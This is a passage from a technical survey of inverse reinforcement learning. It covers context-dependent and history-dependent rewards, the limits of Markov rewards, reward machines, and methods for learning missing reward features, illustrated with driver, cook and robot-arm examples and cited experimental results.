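Contextual inverse reinforcement learning lets the weights vary with the context c, so that R(s) = w(c)·φ(s). In the driver example, it correctly learns separate weights of +1 and −1 for the two roads.

Fitting a separate reward for each context requires demonstrations in every context. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, instead learn the mapping from contexts to rewards, so the learner can act in contexts that had no demonstrations. They tested this on records of physicians treating patients with sepsis. If the mapping is linear, with w(c) = Wc, the reward is a weighted sum of products of one feature and one context variable. With ten features and five context variables, there are 50 weights.

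Such a learner can still be wrong about new contexts. Suppose it describes each road by its speed limit and has seen only motorways with a limit of 120 km/h and school roads with a limit of 30 km/h. If the weight is +1 on the motorways and −1 on the school roads, linear interpolation gives −0.33 for a road with a limit of 60 km/h. The driver's actual weight on that road may be different, and the learner could not detect this from data on the two known contexts.

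The learner may also not know which context it is in. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) covers agents whose objectives have a strict order of priority that changes with context. The method infers the context of each state from a small number of expert demonstrations, but assumes the agent knows everything else about the problem, including the rewards in each context.

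Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, keep the weights constant and let the meaning of the features change. A robot in a kitchen should keep its distance from a hot stove, but the distance is irrelevant when the stove is off. They argue that the person cares equally about safety in both cases and only the importance of the distance differs. They therefore replace each feature with a calibrated feature, a small neural network that takes the original feature and the whole state as inputs, and define the reward as a weighted sum of these. Because a calibrated feature can be any function of its inputs, it could also represent a reversal like the driver's preference about speed.

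To train a calibrated feature, the robot shows a person two states and asks in which state it respects that feature better. The person can also answer that there is no difference, for example when the stove is off in both. In simulations with a robot arm, the method needed a tenth as many questions about overall preferences as methods that learn a shared representation from many tasks. With 5 to 10 such questions, its rewards were up to 15% more accurate than theirs. The simulated people's true rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, which favors the method.

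In a study with 12 people, participants rated the calibrated features as closer to their preferences than the original ones after as few as 25 questions per feature. The ratings leveled off between 50 and 100 questions. Half of the participants had broadly the same preference about how far a robot should keep a sharp utensil from a person, and the other six had five different variants. A single interaction term for everyone would therefore have misrepresented many of them.

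The method did not fully handle the case that motivates it. When context varied continuously, some calibrated features still depended on the distance to the stove even when the stove was off. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to too few random questions in parts of the state space. They also note that the method needs original features that people can understand.

### An experiment with missing interaction terms

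*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo et al., 2026) tests what happens when a learner's features omit interactions. In a simulated eight-zone building, a leader agent sets the insulation and airflow, and a follower agent runs the heating and cooling. The leader doesn't have access to the follower's reward, so it fits a linear reward to the follower's behavior and uses it to predict how the follower will respond to changes in the building.

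In the main setup, the follower's reward penalized the square of each zone's temperature deviation, and the leader's features included these squares. In the first test, the true reward also contained products of two zones' deviations, which the leader's features could not express. In the second, the researchers froze some of the leader's weights. In the third, they gave the leader features for products that the true reward didn't contain.

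| Leader's model of the follower's reward | Leader's return (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Correct features | −129.6 |
| Products missing | −128.4 to −129.5 |
| Three largest weights frozen at their true values | −141.4 |
| Weights of the three least informative features frozen at wrong values | −129.9 |
| Two unnecessary products added | −131.8 |
| Five unnecessary products added | −130.9 |
| No account of the follower's response | −153.2 |

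The missing feature products made no clear difference, since returns varied by about 2 between runs. Freezing the largest weights did more damage, even at their correct values. Kusaka and colleagues attribute this to restricting which parts of the reward estimate can change during learning.

These returns measure the leader's performance and are a poor guide to how accurately it inferred the follower's reward. In the test with products, a leader that knew the true reward did worse, with returns between −171.4 and −155.8. Kusaka and colleagues explain that its exact gradients became unstable, while their method smooths the reward by discarding poorly determined directions. The inferred reward must still be wrong for some combinations of temperatures, because every sum of squares has a contrast of zero and a product of two deviations does not. The leader can still do well if these errors hardly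 change how it adjusts the building.

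## Preferences that depend on history

The charging driver's two conditions held at the same moment, so one extra feature, their product, was enough to express the preference. Other preferences depend on events at different times. Suppose a cook wants to wash their hands before preparing food. If the state records only what the cook is doing now, no feature of that state can express the preference, because the state doesn't include whether the cook's hands are clean.

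### Washing hands and preparing food

Suppose the food is worth 2 points if the cook washed first and 1 point if not, and washing is worth nothing by itself. The learner's features are "washing" and "preparing food", with weights w₁ and w₂. On a normal day the cook does each once. Without discounting, the two orders look the same to the learner:

| Order | Washing total | Food total | True reward | Learner's value |
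|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wash, then prepare food | 1 | 1 | 2 | w₁ + w₂ |
| Prepare food, then wash | 1 | 1 | 1 | w₁ + w₂ |

Every maximum entropy fit therefore gives each order a probability of ½, although a cook with β = 1 washes first on 73% of days. A learner that always prepares food first also matches the features perfectly but earns 1 point less than a cook who always washes first.

Adding other features of the current activity would not help, because any function of the activity has the same total in both orders. Rewards on moves between states can also fail to distinguish the orders. If the cook crosses the middle of the kitchen before, between and after the two tasks, both orders consist of the same four moves. A cook who always washes first still leaves the middle once for the sink and once for the counter, so the choice looks random, with equal odds, to a learner that ignores what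 came before.

With discounting, the learner can distinguish the two orders, but for the wrong reason. With γ = 0.9, the feature totals are (1, 0.9) if the cook washes first and (0.9, 1) otherwise, so the learner's values differ by 0.1(w₁ − w₂). The true values are 1.8 and 1, and a cook with β = 1 washes first on 69% of days. Matching this rate requires 0.1(w₁ − w₂) = 0.8, which makes the weight on washing 8 points larger than the weight on food. The fitted model then reproduces exactly how often the cook chooses each order.

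If there is time for only one task, the cook prefers the food, which is still worth 1 point, and picks it 73% of the time. The fitted model gives odds of e⁸, or about 3,000 to 1, in favor of washing, so the learner washes its hands and serves nothing. The error grows as the discount factor approaches 1. With γ = 0.99, the weights have to differ by 98.

Demonstrations of both situations don't solve the problem. Washing first is optimal only if w₁ is at least w₂, and preparing food when there is time for one task is optimal only if w₂ is at least w₁. Only equal weights satisfy both conditions, and they make the learner indifferent in both situations.

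### What rewards on the current state can express

A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state and action, or on the current transition. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks such rewards can express in a finite environment. They considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. The rankings can be partial. For each, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

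Their main counterexample has two states with two actions each, and the task is to take a different action in each state. Write V(1,2) for the value of taking action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. If the actions don't affect which states the agent visits, a policy's value is the sum of one term per state, so

V(1,2) + V(2,1) = V(1,1) + V(2,2).

The two acceptable policies therefore can't both be better than the two unacceptable ones. This is the same zero contrast that additive rewards have, but across time steps instead of features.

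A more general argument covers environments where actions affect the next state. If a policy isn't optimal, there is a state where changing its action gives a policy that is at least as good from the start. Changing one action in either acceptable policy gives an unacceptable one, so both acceptable policies would have to be optimal. Every action they take would then be optimal, and so would the unacceptable policies that combine those actions. For the same reason, no Markov reward expresses the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. The four acceptable policies differ in every cell, so changing one into another a single action at a time always passes through unacceptable policies.

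Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. List the fringe, which contains every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
2. Compute how often each acceptable and each fringe policy visits every state-action pair, with discounting. A policy's value is a weighted sum of these visits, with the unknown rewards as weights.
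3. Use a linear program to find rewards that give all acceptable policies the same value and every fringe policy a value at least ε lower, with ε as large as possible.
4. Return the rewards if ε is positive. Otherwise report that no reward exists.

The fringe is enough because a series of single improvements leads from any unacceptable policy to the optimal one, and the last unacceptable policy in that series is on the fringe. The procedure takes polynomial time, but Abel and colleagues proved that a version of the problem restricted to a finite set of reward values is NP-hard.

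For rankings of trajectories, the program compares discounted totals directly. With γ = 0.9, the cook's two preferences require

0.1(r₁ − r₂) ≥ ε and r₂ − r₁ ≥ ε,

where r₁ is the reward for washing and r₂ the reward for preparing food. Multiplying the first condition by 10 and adding the second gives 0 ≥ 11ε, so ε can't be positive and no reward on the current activity works.

Abel and colleagues ran the procedure on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of these sets were inexpressible, and the inexpressible share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

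### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied three kinds of preference that are common in practice. They required a reward to rank all policies correctly, because a learner rarely finds the best policy. If the reward only has to make one policy optimal, a suitable Markov reward always exists when that policy is deterministic and depends only on the state.

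The first kind combines several objectives, each with its own reward. Skalse and Abate proved that a Markov reward can express such a combination only if a weighted sum of the objectives does. Suppose three policies earn (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) on two objectives, and a person cares about the smaller of the two totals. The third policy is best because its smaller total is 2, while the others' are 0. Any weighted sum gives the third policy the average of the other two policies' scores, so it can't rank the third above both. Except in degenerate cases, a Markov reward also can't express strict priorities among objectives, or the aim of maximizing one objective while keeping another above a threshold.

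This result also applies to feature expectations, because each feature can be treated as an objective. If a demonstrator ranks policies by their feature expectations in a way that no weighted sum reproduces, then no Markov reward reproduces the ranking either, no matter how many state features the designer adds.

The second kind is aversion to risk. Suppose a person values a total of G points at √G and can have either 5 points for certain or a 50% chance of 11. Someone with no points should take the 5, which is worth 2.24 against 1.66 for the gamble. Someone who already has 100 points should gamble, because the gamble is worth 10.27 and the safe option 10.25. The choice depends on past earnings, which the current state may not record. Skalse and Abate considered transformations of total reward that preserve the ranking of all conceivable trajectories. They proved that, for discount factors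 of at least 0.5, a Markov reward can produce the transformed total only if the transformation is a rescaling by a positive constant, the addition of a constant, or both. Particular environments can allow more. If all the reward comes at the end and the final state reveals the whole path, a designer can apply any transformation, but the resulting reward won't work in other environments.

The third kind concerns what an agent could do, as in the instruction "always be able to return to the start". Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. In any one environment, some Markov reward expresses the instruction, for example by penalizing every state from which the agent can't return. No single reward does so in all environments, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. A reward learned from demonstrations in one building could therefore rank policies correctly there but wrongly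 in another.

### The axiom behind Markov rewards

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. They start from preferences between probability distributions over histories. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms require that a person can compare any two distributions, has no cyclical preferences, doesn't change a preference when both sides are mixed equally with a third option, and has a break-even mixture between a better and a worse option. These axioms guarantee a utility u for whole histories. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. For any transition t and any two futures A and B, it requires

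u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on t but not on A or B. In other words, an event may shrink all later differences in value, but only by a common factor. They proved that the five axioms hold exactly when u is a sum of Markov rewards discounted by γ(t).

The cook's preferences violate the fifth axiom. Without washing, preparing food, reading the paper and resting are worth 1, 1 and 0. After washing, they are worth 2, 1 and 0. Washing doubles the difference in value between preparing food and resting but doesn't change the difference between reading and resting, so no single factor γ(washing) fits both.

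Dropping one of the other axioms allows more preferences. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards used together can characterize any set of deterministic policies, including the set in Abel and colleagues' counterexample. Bowling and colleagues note that this always violates at least one axiom.

### Adding memory to the state

The usual repair is to record the relevant event in the state. For the cook, let c be 1 if the hands are clean and 0 otherwise. Washing sets c to 1, and handling rubbish sets it back to 0. The reward is then

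R = (preparing food) + c × (preparing food),

which gives 2 points with clean hands and 1 without. The preference about order has become a conjunction over the larger state, so the learner needs the product as a feature. With c alone, it would reward resting with clean hands.

For the risk-averse person, the state leaves out the amount earned so far. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) lets the learner's policy depend on this amount so that it can match the whole distribution of a demonstrator's returns, which policies based only on the current state can't do in general.

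Each yes-or-no memory can double the number of states, so m memories multiply it by up to 2ᵐ. A grid of 16 cells becomes 128 states with three memories and 16,384 with ten. A reward machine often needs fewer. It is a small finite automaton in which events such as "washed" or "entered room B" cause moves between nodes, and the reward depends on the node and the event. As *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) explains, the reward is Markov once the state includes the current node, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms work again. The cook's machine has two nodes, for clean and dirty hands. A robot that patrols four rooms in a fixed order needs four nodes, while separate memories of which rooms it has visited would have 16 combinations.

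As these repairs suggest, any reward is Markov in principle if the state is rich enough, which is an objection to the idea of history-dependent preferences. Bowling and colleagues show that the first four axioms alone give a reward for each transition t after a history h, equal to u(h, then t) − u(h). But the state may then have to record the entire past. With five activities and ten steps, there are about 9.8 million histories, compared with ten combinations of activity and clean hands. A separate weight for each history would also prevent the learner from generalizing, as a separate weight for every combination of features does.

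The designer therefore still has to decide what to remember, and can get this wrong just as they can choose the wrong features. A larger state also cannot recover information that nobody recorded. If the cook washed their hands before the camera was switched on, they will appear in the data to prepare food with unwashed hands. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) argues that human demonstrators inevitably draw on earlier observations and other unrecorded information, even when they try not to.

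### Learning the memory from demonstrations

A learner can also try to infer the machine itself. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, search for the reward machine with the highest posterior score, given demonstrations that include the events before each action. For each candidate machine, they add its node to the state, compute the values of all actions and score the demonstrated ones with the noisy-choice model. They then change the machine at random and usually keep changes that improve the score. They tested this on three small grids, with noisy demonstrators:

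| Task | Demonstrator's average reward | Learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge, drying off first if wet | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bring coffee to the office | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Choose between weak and strong coffee | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner did better than the demonstrator in the coffee tasks because it inferred a good reward and then optimized that reward without noise. However, Topper and colleagues gave it the number of nodes and the possible reward values in advance.

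The method in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) needs only an upper limit on the number of nodes. If a demonstrator acts differently in the same state after two different histories, the machine must be in different nodes after those histories. In the middle of the kitchen, for example, the cook goes to the sink before washing and to the counter afterwards, so there must be at least two nodes. The method collects all such pairs of histories, uses a logic solver to find the smallest machine that puts the two histories in each pair in different nodes, and then fits the rewards by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

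They proved that histories of length |S|u² are long enough, where |S| is the number of states and u the limit on nodes. If the true machine and a candidate run side by side, there are at most |S|u² combinations of state, true node and candidate node, so a longer history must repeat one. Cutting out the loop leaves a shorter history that ends in the same combination, so any disagreement between the machines also appears after the shorter history. For the patrol task with 16 cells and four nodes, the bound is 256, but length 6 was enough in practice. A later version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), also applied the approach to a robotic arm and to data from experiments with mice.

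Some machines remain ambiguous. In one task, a robot earns 1 point per step forever once it has stacked blocks in the right order, and nothing forever if it passes through a forbidden arrangement. Its actions after either outcome don't affect its reward, so the demonstrator then acts at random. More than 1,000 four-node machines fit this behavior, and so does one with three nodes.

These methods assume that someone has already defined the events. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) removed this assumption by learning from raw states which cells count as which event. The difficulty is the number of pairs of histories that the machine must separate. For the patrol task, histories of up to nine steps gave 414 million such pairs, which took about 25 GB of memory. They therefore query only the pairs on which the remaining candidate machines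 are most evenly divided. This reduced the pairs to 292,000 and the memory to 0.15 GB, and halved the running time. The method found the true machine, up to renaming, in 96.6% of 30 trials. It still requires a small, discrete environment and the demonstrator's exact action probabilities after each queried history. *FORM* (2025) similarly reports that a method that learns machines as logical rules quickly becomes infeasible as the numbers of nodes and events grow.

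A correct task structure can carry over to new environments better than a copied policy or a proxy weight. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026), a simulated underwater robot had to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish while avoiding coral, preferably with the shipwreck first. From 1,000 example sequences, the method recovered the exact structure of the automaton that generated them, with probabilities within 0.02 of the true ones. When the researchers moved the fish onto the route to the shipwreck, the robot used the same automaton to plan a path that visited the fish first and still completed the task.

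A learned machine may also wrongly treat memory as part of the reward. Shehab and colleagues distinguish between remembering progress through a task and remembering past observations because they reveal something hidden about the present. For example, a cook who heard the doorbell a minute ago goes to the door because guests are probably waiting, not because of a preference about the order of bells and doors. If the state doesn't record whether guests are waiting, a learner that assumes the state is complete will attribute the doorbell's effect on the cook to the reward.

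## Finding the missing features

In the examples so far, whoever repaired the reward class already knew what was missing: lighting for the driver, a product of two features for charging, clean hands for the cook. Some methods search for the missing features. Most of these combine inputs the learner already has, while others query a person or a language model.

In two test towns, the driver cares only about lighting, with a weight of 2, and the designer's only feature is road type. In the eight-route town from before, the map doesn't record lighting, and the fit gives main roads a weight of 0.80. In the other, the matched town, the map does record lighting, but all four main roads are lit and all four side roads are dark. A weight of 2 on road type then reproduces the driver's choices exactly, so there is no misfit from which to detect the missing feature. The mistake would show only elsewhere,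 for example where roadworks leave just a dark main road and a lit side road open.

### Combining simple components

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an algorithm called FIRL that builds conjunctions automatically. The designer lists simple components, such as "has a charger", without knowing which combinations matter. FIRL then alternates between two steps:

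1. Find a reward for every state that makes the demonstrated actions optimal and stays as close as possible to the span of the current features.
2. Fit a regression tree to these rewards. The tree splits the states by one component at a time, and each of its final groups becomes a feature for the next round.

For the charging driver, splitting on "has a charger" separates places with an average reward of ½ from places with a reward of 0. Splitting the charger places by "has a free space" then gives groups with rewards of 1 and 0. The tree now has three groups, so a weighted sum of three indicator features, one per group, expresses the driver's reward. With ten listed components, three groups would still be enough, whereas a learner that uses every conjunction would need 1,023 weights.

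A tree that accepts only splits that immediately reduce the error can miss features that are useful only in combination. Suppose a driver likes quiet roads by day and busy roads at night. Splitting by time of day leaves an average reward of ½ in both groups, and so does splitting by traffic, so the tree makes neither split and misses the combination.

In 2007, Ratliff and colleagues had proposed a different way to add features, based on boosting. Their method fits a linear reward and plans a path under it, with a bonus for departing from the demonstration. It then trains a classifier to separate the states on the planned path from those on the demonstrated path. The classifier's output becomes a new feature, and the method refits the reward.

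Levine and colleagues compared the two on a simulated highway with many irrelevant features. One demonstrator liked to drive fast but not in the right lane.

| Method | Choices mispredicted | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0% | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 2.31 |
| Boosting, starting from one relevant feature | 24.1% | 2.41 |
| Boosting, starting from all features | 27.2% | 1.07 |
| Linear reward, without boosting | 27.0% | 1.07 |

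Boosting from the full list didn't help because the method can't discard irrelevant features. When Levine and colleagues started it from a single speed feature they knew to be relevant, the average speed came into line with the demonstrator's, but the policy still sometimes sped in the right lane. Levine and colleagues, who developed FIRL and built it to handle this highway, suggest that the classifiers do worse because they compare only two paths, while FIRL uses the reward of every state.

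FIRL also has limits that later researchers wanted to remove. According to *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, FIRL isn't suitable for continuous states and needs hand-made integer components, and the boosting method does badly when the demonstrators aren't experts.

### A prior over conjunctions

Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the features as unknowns and used Bayesian inference to find them. Each feature is a conjunction in which a component can appear, appear negated, or be absent. Ten components give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible conjunctions, so the prior has to favor short lists of short conjunctions.

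They used the Indian buffet process as a prior, which works through the components one at a time. The m-th component joins each existing conjunction with probability equal to the number of earlier components in it, divided by m. It also starts a random number of new conjunctions, α/m on average. With α = 1 and ten components, the expected number of conjunctions is 1 + ½ + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9, but there is no upper limit. Another part of the prior favors leaving out most components.

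The algorithm makes random changes to the conjunctions and their weights, and keeps each change with a probability that depends on the prior and on how well the noisy-choice model then explains the demonstrations. The learned reward is the average of many reward functions sampled this way.

Choi and Kim tested this on a grid with colored objects. The true reward was 1 near both of two colors, −2 near the first color only and 0 elsewhere. Their method found four features where FIRL produced 21, and its policies were better. They attribute this mainly to FIRL's tree, which puts each state in exactly one group, so no two features can apply to the same state. Two of the four features wrongly involved a third color that has no effect on the true reward, so every place far from objects of that color got a small extra reward. Near those objects, the learned penalty was 2.2 times as large as the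 learned bonus, and elsewhere it was 1.3 times as large, when it should have been twice as large everywhere.

They also predicted the routes of San Francisco taxis from 500 trips. The components described each road's type, speed limit and number of lanes, whether it was one-way, and the angle of each turn.

| Method | Turns predicted | Distance on the predicted roads |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
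| Maximum entropy, single components | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| Bayesian, single components | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| Bayesian, learned conjunctions | 86.3% | 48.7% |

The improvement over maximum entropy is about 6 percentage points in both columns, but most of it comes from the Bayesian method. The conjunctions add less than 2 points. Six of the nine learned features were single components, such as "hard left turn", so a weighted sum may already have been close to what these drivers wanted.

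None of these algorithms can help in the eight-route town, because conjunctions of road type with itself or its negation are road type again, so the fitted weight stays at 0.80. Choi and Kim explicitly state the assumption that an expert has to supply every component that may influence the reward.

In the matched town, an algorithm that starts from the designer's feature gains nothing by adding lighting, because road type already explains all the data. If it starts from both components, splitting a tree by road type or by lighting reduces the error by the same amount, and the algorithm picks one by an arbitrary rule. Choi and Kim's prior treats all components alike, so it would leave the two explanations equally probable after any number of trips, which at least reflects the data accurately.

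### Nonlinear rewards over given inputs

A learner can also skip explicit conjunctions and fit a flexible function of its inputs. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, did this with a probability distribution over functions that gives similar inputs similar values. In their model, the rewards of two states with features x and x′ have a correlation of

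exp( −½ Σᵢ λᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² ),

where λᵢ is the relevance of feature i. If the relevance of "has a charger" is 0.1, two places that differ only in this feature have rewards with a correlation of 0.95, so the charger hardly matters. If its relevance is 4, the correlation drops to 0.14, and the rewards can be very different.

The method chooses some reference states, usually those in the demonstrations plus some random ones. It gives each a provisional reward and interpolates the rewards of all other states. Then it adjusts the provisional rewards and the relevances together to make the demonstrations likely under the maximum entropy model, while penalizing complicated rewards. The adjustment can get stuck at a poor solution, so Levine and colleagues restart it from several random points.

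On a 32 by 32 grid with colored objects, the Gaussian process method needed only 16 demonstrations of eight steps each to learn a reward that led to policies as good as those from the true reward. It did equally well as the number of colors increased from two to 12, although only two mattered. Linear maximum entropy learning did worse because its reward class didn't contain the true reward. FIRL also did worse, probably because it assumes perfect demonstrations. The simulated demonstrators followed exactly the noise model that the Gaussian process method assumes, which may have helped it.

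Interpolation gets slower as the number of reference states grows. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaces it with a neural network, whose running time after training doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. With a network R_θ, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

Σₛ (demonstrator's visits to s − model's visits to s) · ∂R_θ(s)/∂θ.

For a linear reward, the derivative of R is the feature vector, so this reduces to the difference in feature averages from the maximum entropy section. The driver picks the place with both a charger and a space 71% of the time and each of the other three about 10% of the time. An untrained network that rates all places equally predicts 25% for each, so training raises the reward of the place with both and lowers the rewards of the other three. A network can represent this reward with a single hidden unit, max(0, a + b − 1), which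 is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise.

The deep method matched earlier ones on existing benchmarks and did better on one where the reward changes sharply from place to place. A version with wider convolutions, which combine the inputs of neighboring cells, could work on raw inputs without precomputed spatial features.

In large environments, the learner can't compute how often the model visits each state. Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, estimates the visits by sampling trajectories from a policy trained on the current reward. This made it practical to learn rewards for robots from raw states, but the rewards are harder to interpret. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) tries to avoid this problem by automatically selecting a small set of relevant state features and building a compact reward from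 them, for simulated robots with many continuous state variables.

More flexible reward functions don't solve the problem in the eight-route town either. Any function f of a feature x that is 0 or 1 equals f(0) + [f(1) − f(0)]·x, which is linear in x. A Gaussian process or a deep network with road type as its only input therefore has the same best fit as the linear model, with main roads worth 0.80 more than side roads.

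If the inputs include each route's position on the map, a network can give every route its own reward and reproduce the driver's choices exactly. Its planner then earns the full 2 points per trip. But the network has learned where the lit routes are, not that the driver wants light, so its reward is no use in a new town.

In the matched town, a network given both road type and lighting as inputs may rely on either or both. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* describes a similar problem in robotics. A person demonstrating how to move a cup while avoiding a laptop may also keep the cup upright or follow a curved path, and a flexible reward function can learn to reward any of these. The question of how much data is needed to rule out the alternatives applies to richer reward classes in general.

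### Teaching a feature by hand

A demonstration reflects all of a person's preferences together, so a learner has to infer both which features matter and how much. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) proposed teaching the two separately. When a robot can't explain a correction with its existing features, it asks the person to teach the missing one. The robot learns this feature as a new function of its raw inputs, whereas Haug and colleagues' TRGREEDY, which also adds features one at a time, picks them from a fixed list.

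The method has five steps:

1. The robot estimates β for the correction. If β is above a threshold, the robot updates its weights as usual. If β is below it, the robot starts learning a feature.
2. The person gives several feature traces. In each one, they guide the arm from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop outwards to a comfortable distance.
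3. The robot trains a neural network φ, with values from 0 to 1, to decrease along every trace.
4. It adds φ to its features with a weight of 0.
5. It goes back to the original correction, updates its weights with the new feature included, and plans a new path.

The traces become training data through the noisy-choice model. For two states on a trace, s before s′, the network should give a high value to

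P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

Every earlier state in a trace should have a higher value than every later one, so a trace of 39 states, the average in the experiments, gives 39 × 38/2 = 741 ordered pairs. Ten traces give 7,410. Another 90 pairs train the network to give all traces about the same starting value and about the same ending value. If a person can't start a trace at the top of the scale or finish at the bottom, they can rate its two ends from 0 to 10 instead.

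Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with seven joints, using 27 raw inputs: the positions of the joints and objects, and the orientation of the hand. They taught it six features:

- the hand's distance from the table
- whether a coffee cup is upright
- closeness to a laptop
- closeness to a laptop that stands in a different place during the test
- closeness to a person, with more distance needed in front than at the side
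- closeness to two objects, with a smaller penalty for passing between them

The network was trained on random subsets of the traces collected for each feature, 20 for most features and 40 each for the moved laptop and the two objects. Its errors on 10,000 random arm positions were far below those of an untrained network and mostly fell as the number of traces grew. With ten traces, the learned features looked very similar to the true ones, except for the two objects, where the network learned only the general shape.

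Bobu and colleagues then compared learning a missing feature with learning a deep reward from demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the robot already had one relevant and one irrelevant feature, but lacked a second relevant one. The deep reward could also use the known features and received more data (61 states per demonstration, against 39 per trace), but its error was higher for every number of demonstrations up to ten and didn't fall consistently as they added more. The robot also planned significantly better paths with the reward learned using feature traces (p = 0.0001). They concede that the deep reward might catch up if given many more demonstrations, which would mean more work for the person.

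A study with 12 people tested whether non-experts can give useful traces. Because of the pandemic, they used a cursor to move a simulated arm, and each gave ten traces for each of three features. The features learned from their traces were much closer to the truth than an untrained network (p < 0.0001) and not significantly worse than the experts' (p = 0.0964), though with so few people the study could easily have missed a real difference. Rewards built on the participants' features were also more accurate than the deep reward, even though the deep reward was learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. Experts still supplied the corrections that set the weights.

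All participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. In practice, a person who pushes a robot's arm has to express their own dissatisfaction in words, or at least in movements. Bobu and colleagues note that this may be hard for abstract features such as comfort, and tedious for features that change abruptly, such as constraints. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* describes using a later version of the method to teach a whole reward from scratch, one feature at a time. This usually outperformed the deep reward, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

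Traces fail if the raw inputs contain no information about the feature. Suppose a person cares about how full the cup is, and pours it out slowly while the arm stays still. All 27 inputs stay the same, so the network gives each ordered pair a probability of ½, and the loss stays at ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per pair no matter how long it trains. The robot could take this as a sign that it needs another sensor. If the arm moves during the pouring, the loss falls, but the network has learned to track the movement rather than how full the cup is.

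Traces are much better suited than demonstrations to separating two features that vary together in every demonstration, because the person can move the arm in ways that no task requires. If every trace away from the laptop also rises, "close to the laptop" and "close to the table" rank the states in the same order. A single trace at constant height is enough to tell them apart, because it gives 741 pairs of states that differ in distance from the laptop and none that differ in height. Correlated inputs still caused trouble in practice. Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to train on positions and orientations together, so they used one or the other for each feature.

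The robot has to ask for traces first, though, and it never would in a situation like the matched town, because a visible feature that always accompanies the missing one explains the correction well and so β stays high. This happened in the earlier experiment, where the robot had no feature for people's bodies and the paths people used to avoid their bodies also kept well away from the laptop.

### Features that are present but poorly demonstrated

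A robot can also learn the wrong weight for a feature it already has. Someone demonstrating how to carry a cup across a cluttered table may concentrate on keeping it upright and ignore the laptop, even though they care about it. Unlike a missing feature, this error can be corrected with a few careful demonstrations near the laptop, as long as the robot can identify which feature to ask about.

The robot that Merker and colleagues built infers which features a demonstrator neglected from the variance of each feature across demonstrations, since people who care about a feature and attend to it tend to keep it within a narrow range. For each feature, the researchers simulate demonstrators who attend to it and demonstrators who ignore it, and record the variances for each group. The robot then calculates which set of neglected features best explains the variances it observes.

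Suppose the distance to the laptop typically has a variance of 1 across ten demonstrations if people attend to it and 4 if they don't. If the sample variances follow a scaled chi-squared distribution, as they approximately did in the experiments, an observed variance of 3 makes neglect about 49 times as likely as attention, before accounting for the prior. A variance of 2 makes it only 1.7 times as likely.

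A high variance could also mean that the person doesn't care about the feature, so the robot tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations. When it fits the weights, it assumes a high β for that feature in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones. For the other features, it assumes the reverse.

In simulations with four features, an arm carrying a cup recovered the reward from at most five extra demonstrations more quickly than one that asked about random features. The exception was the table feature, where the initial demonstrations already led to good behavior. The study with a real arm had 12 participants, each of whom gave extra demonstrations under three conditions:

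| What the robot did before the new demonstrations | Change in normalized reward |
|---|---|
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |
| Showed its current behavior | −0.016 |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |

Naming the feature did significantly better than the other two conditions (p < 0.001), but the gain was only about 2% of the range of possible rewards. The gain also depended on the different values of β. Without them, the demonstrations that followed an explanation lowered the reward by 0.017, about as much as the others. With them in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. So the explanation helped mostly by letting the learner know what each demonstration was about. The robot also always named the right feature, which it might not do outside the experiment.

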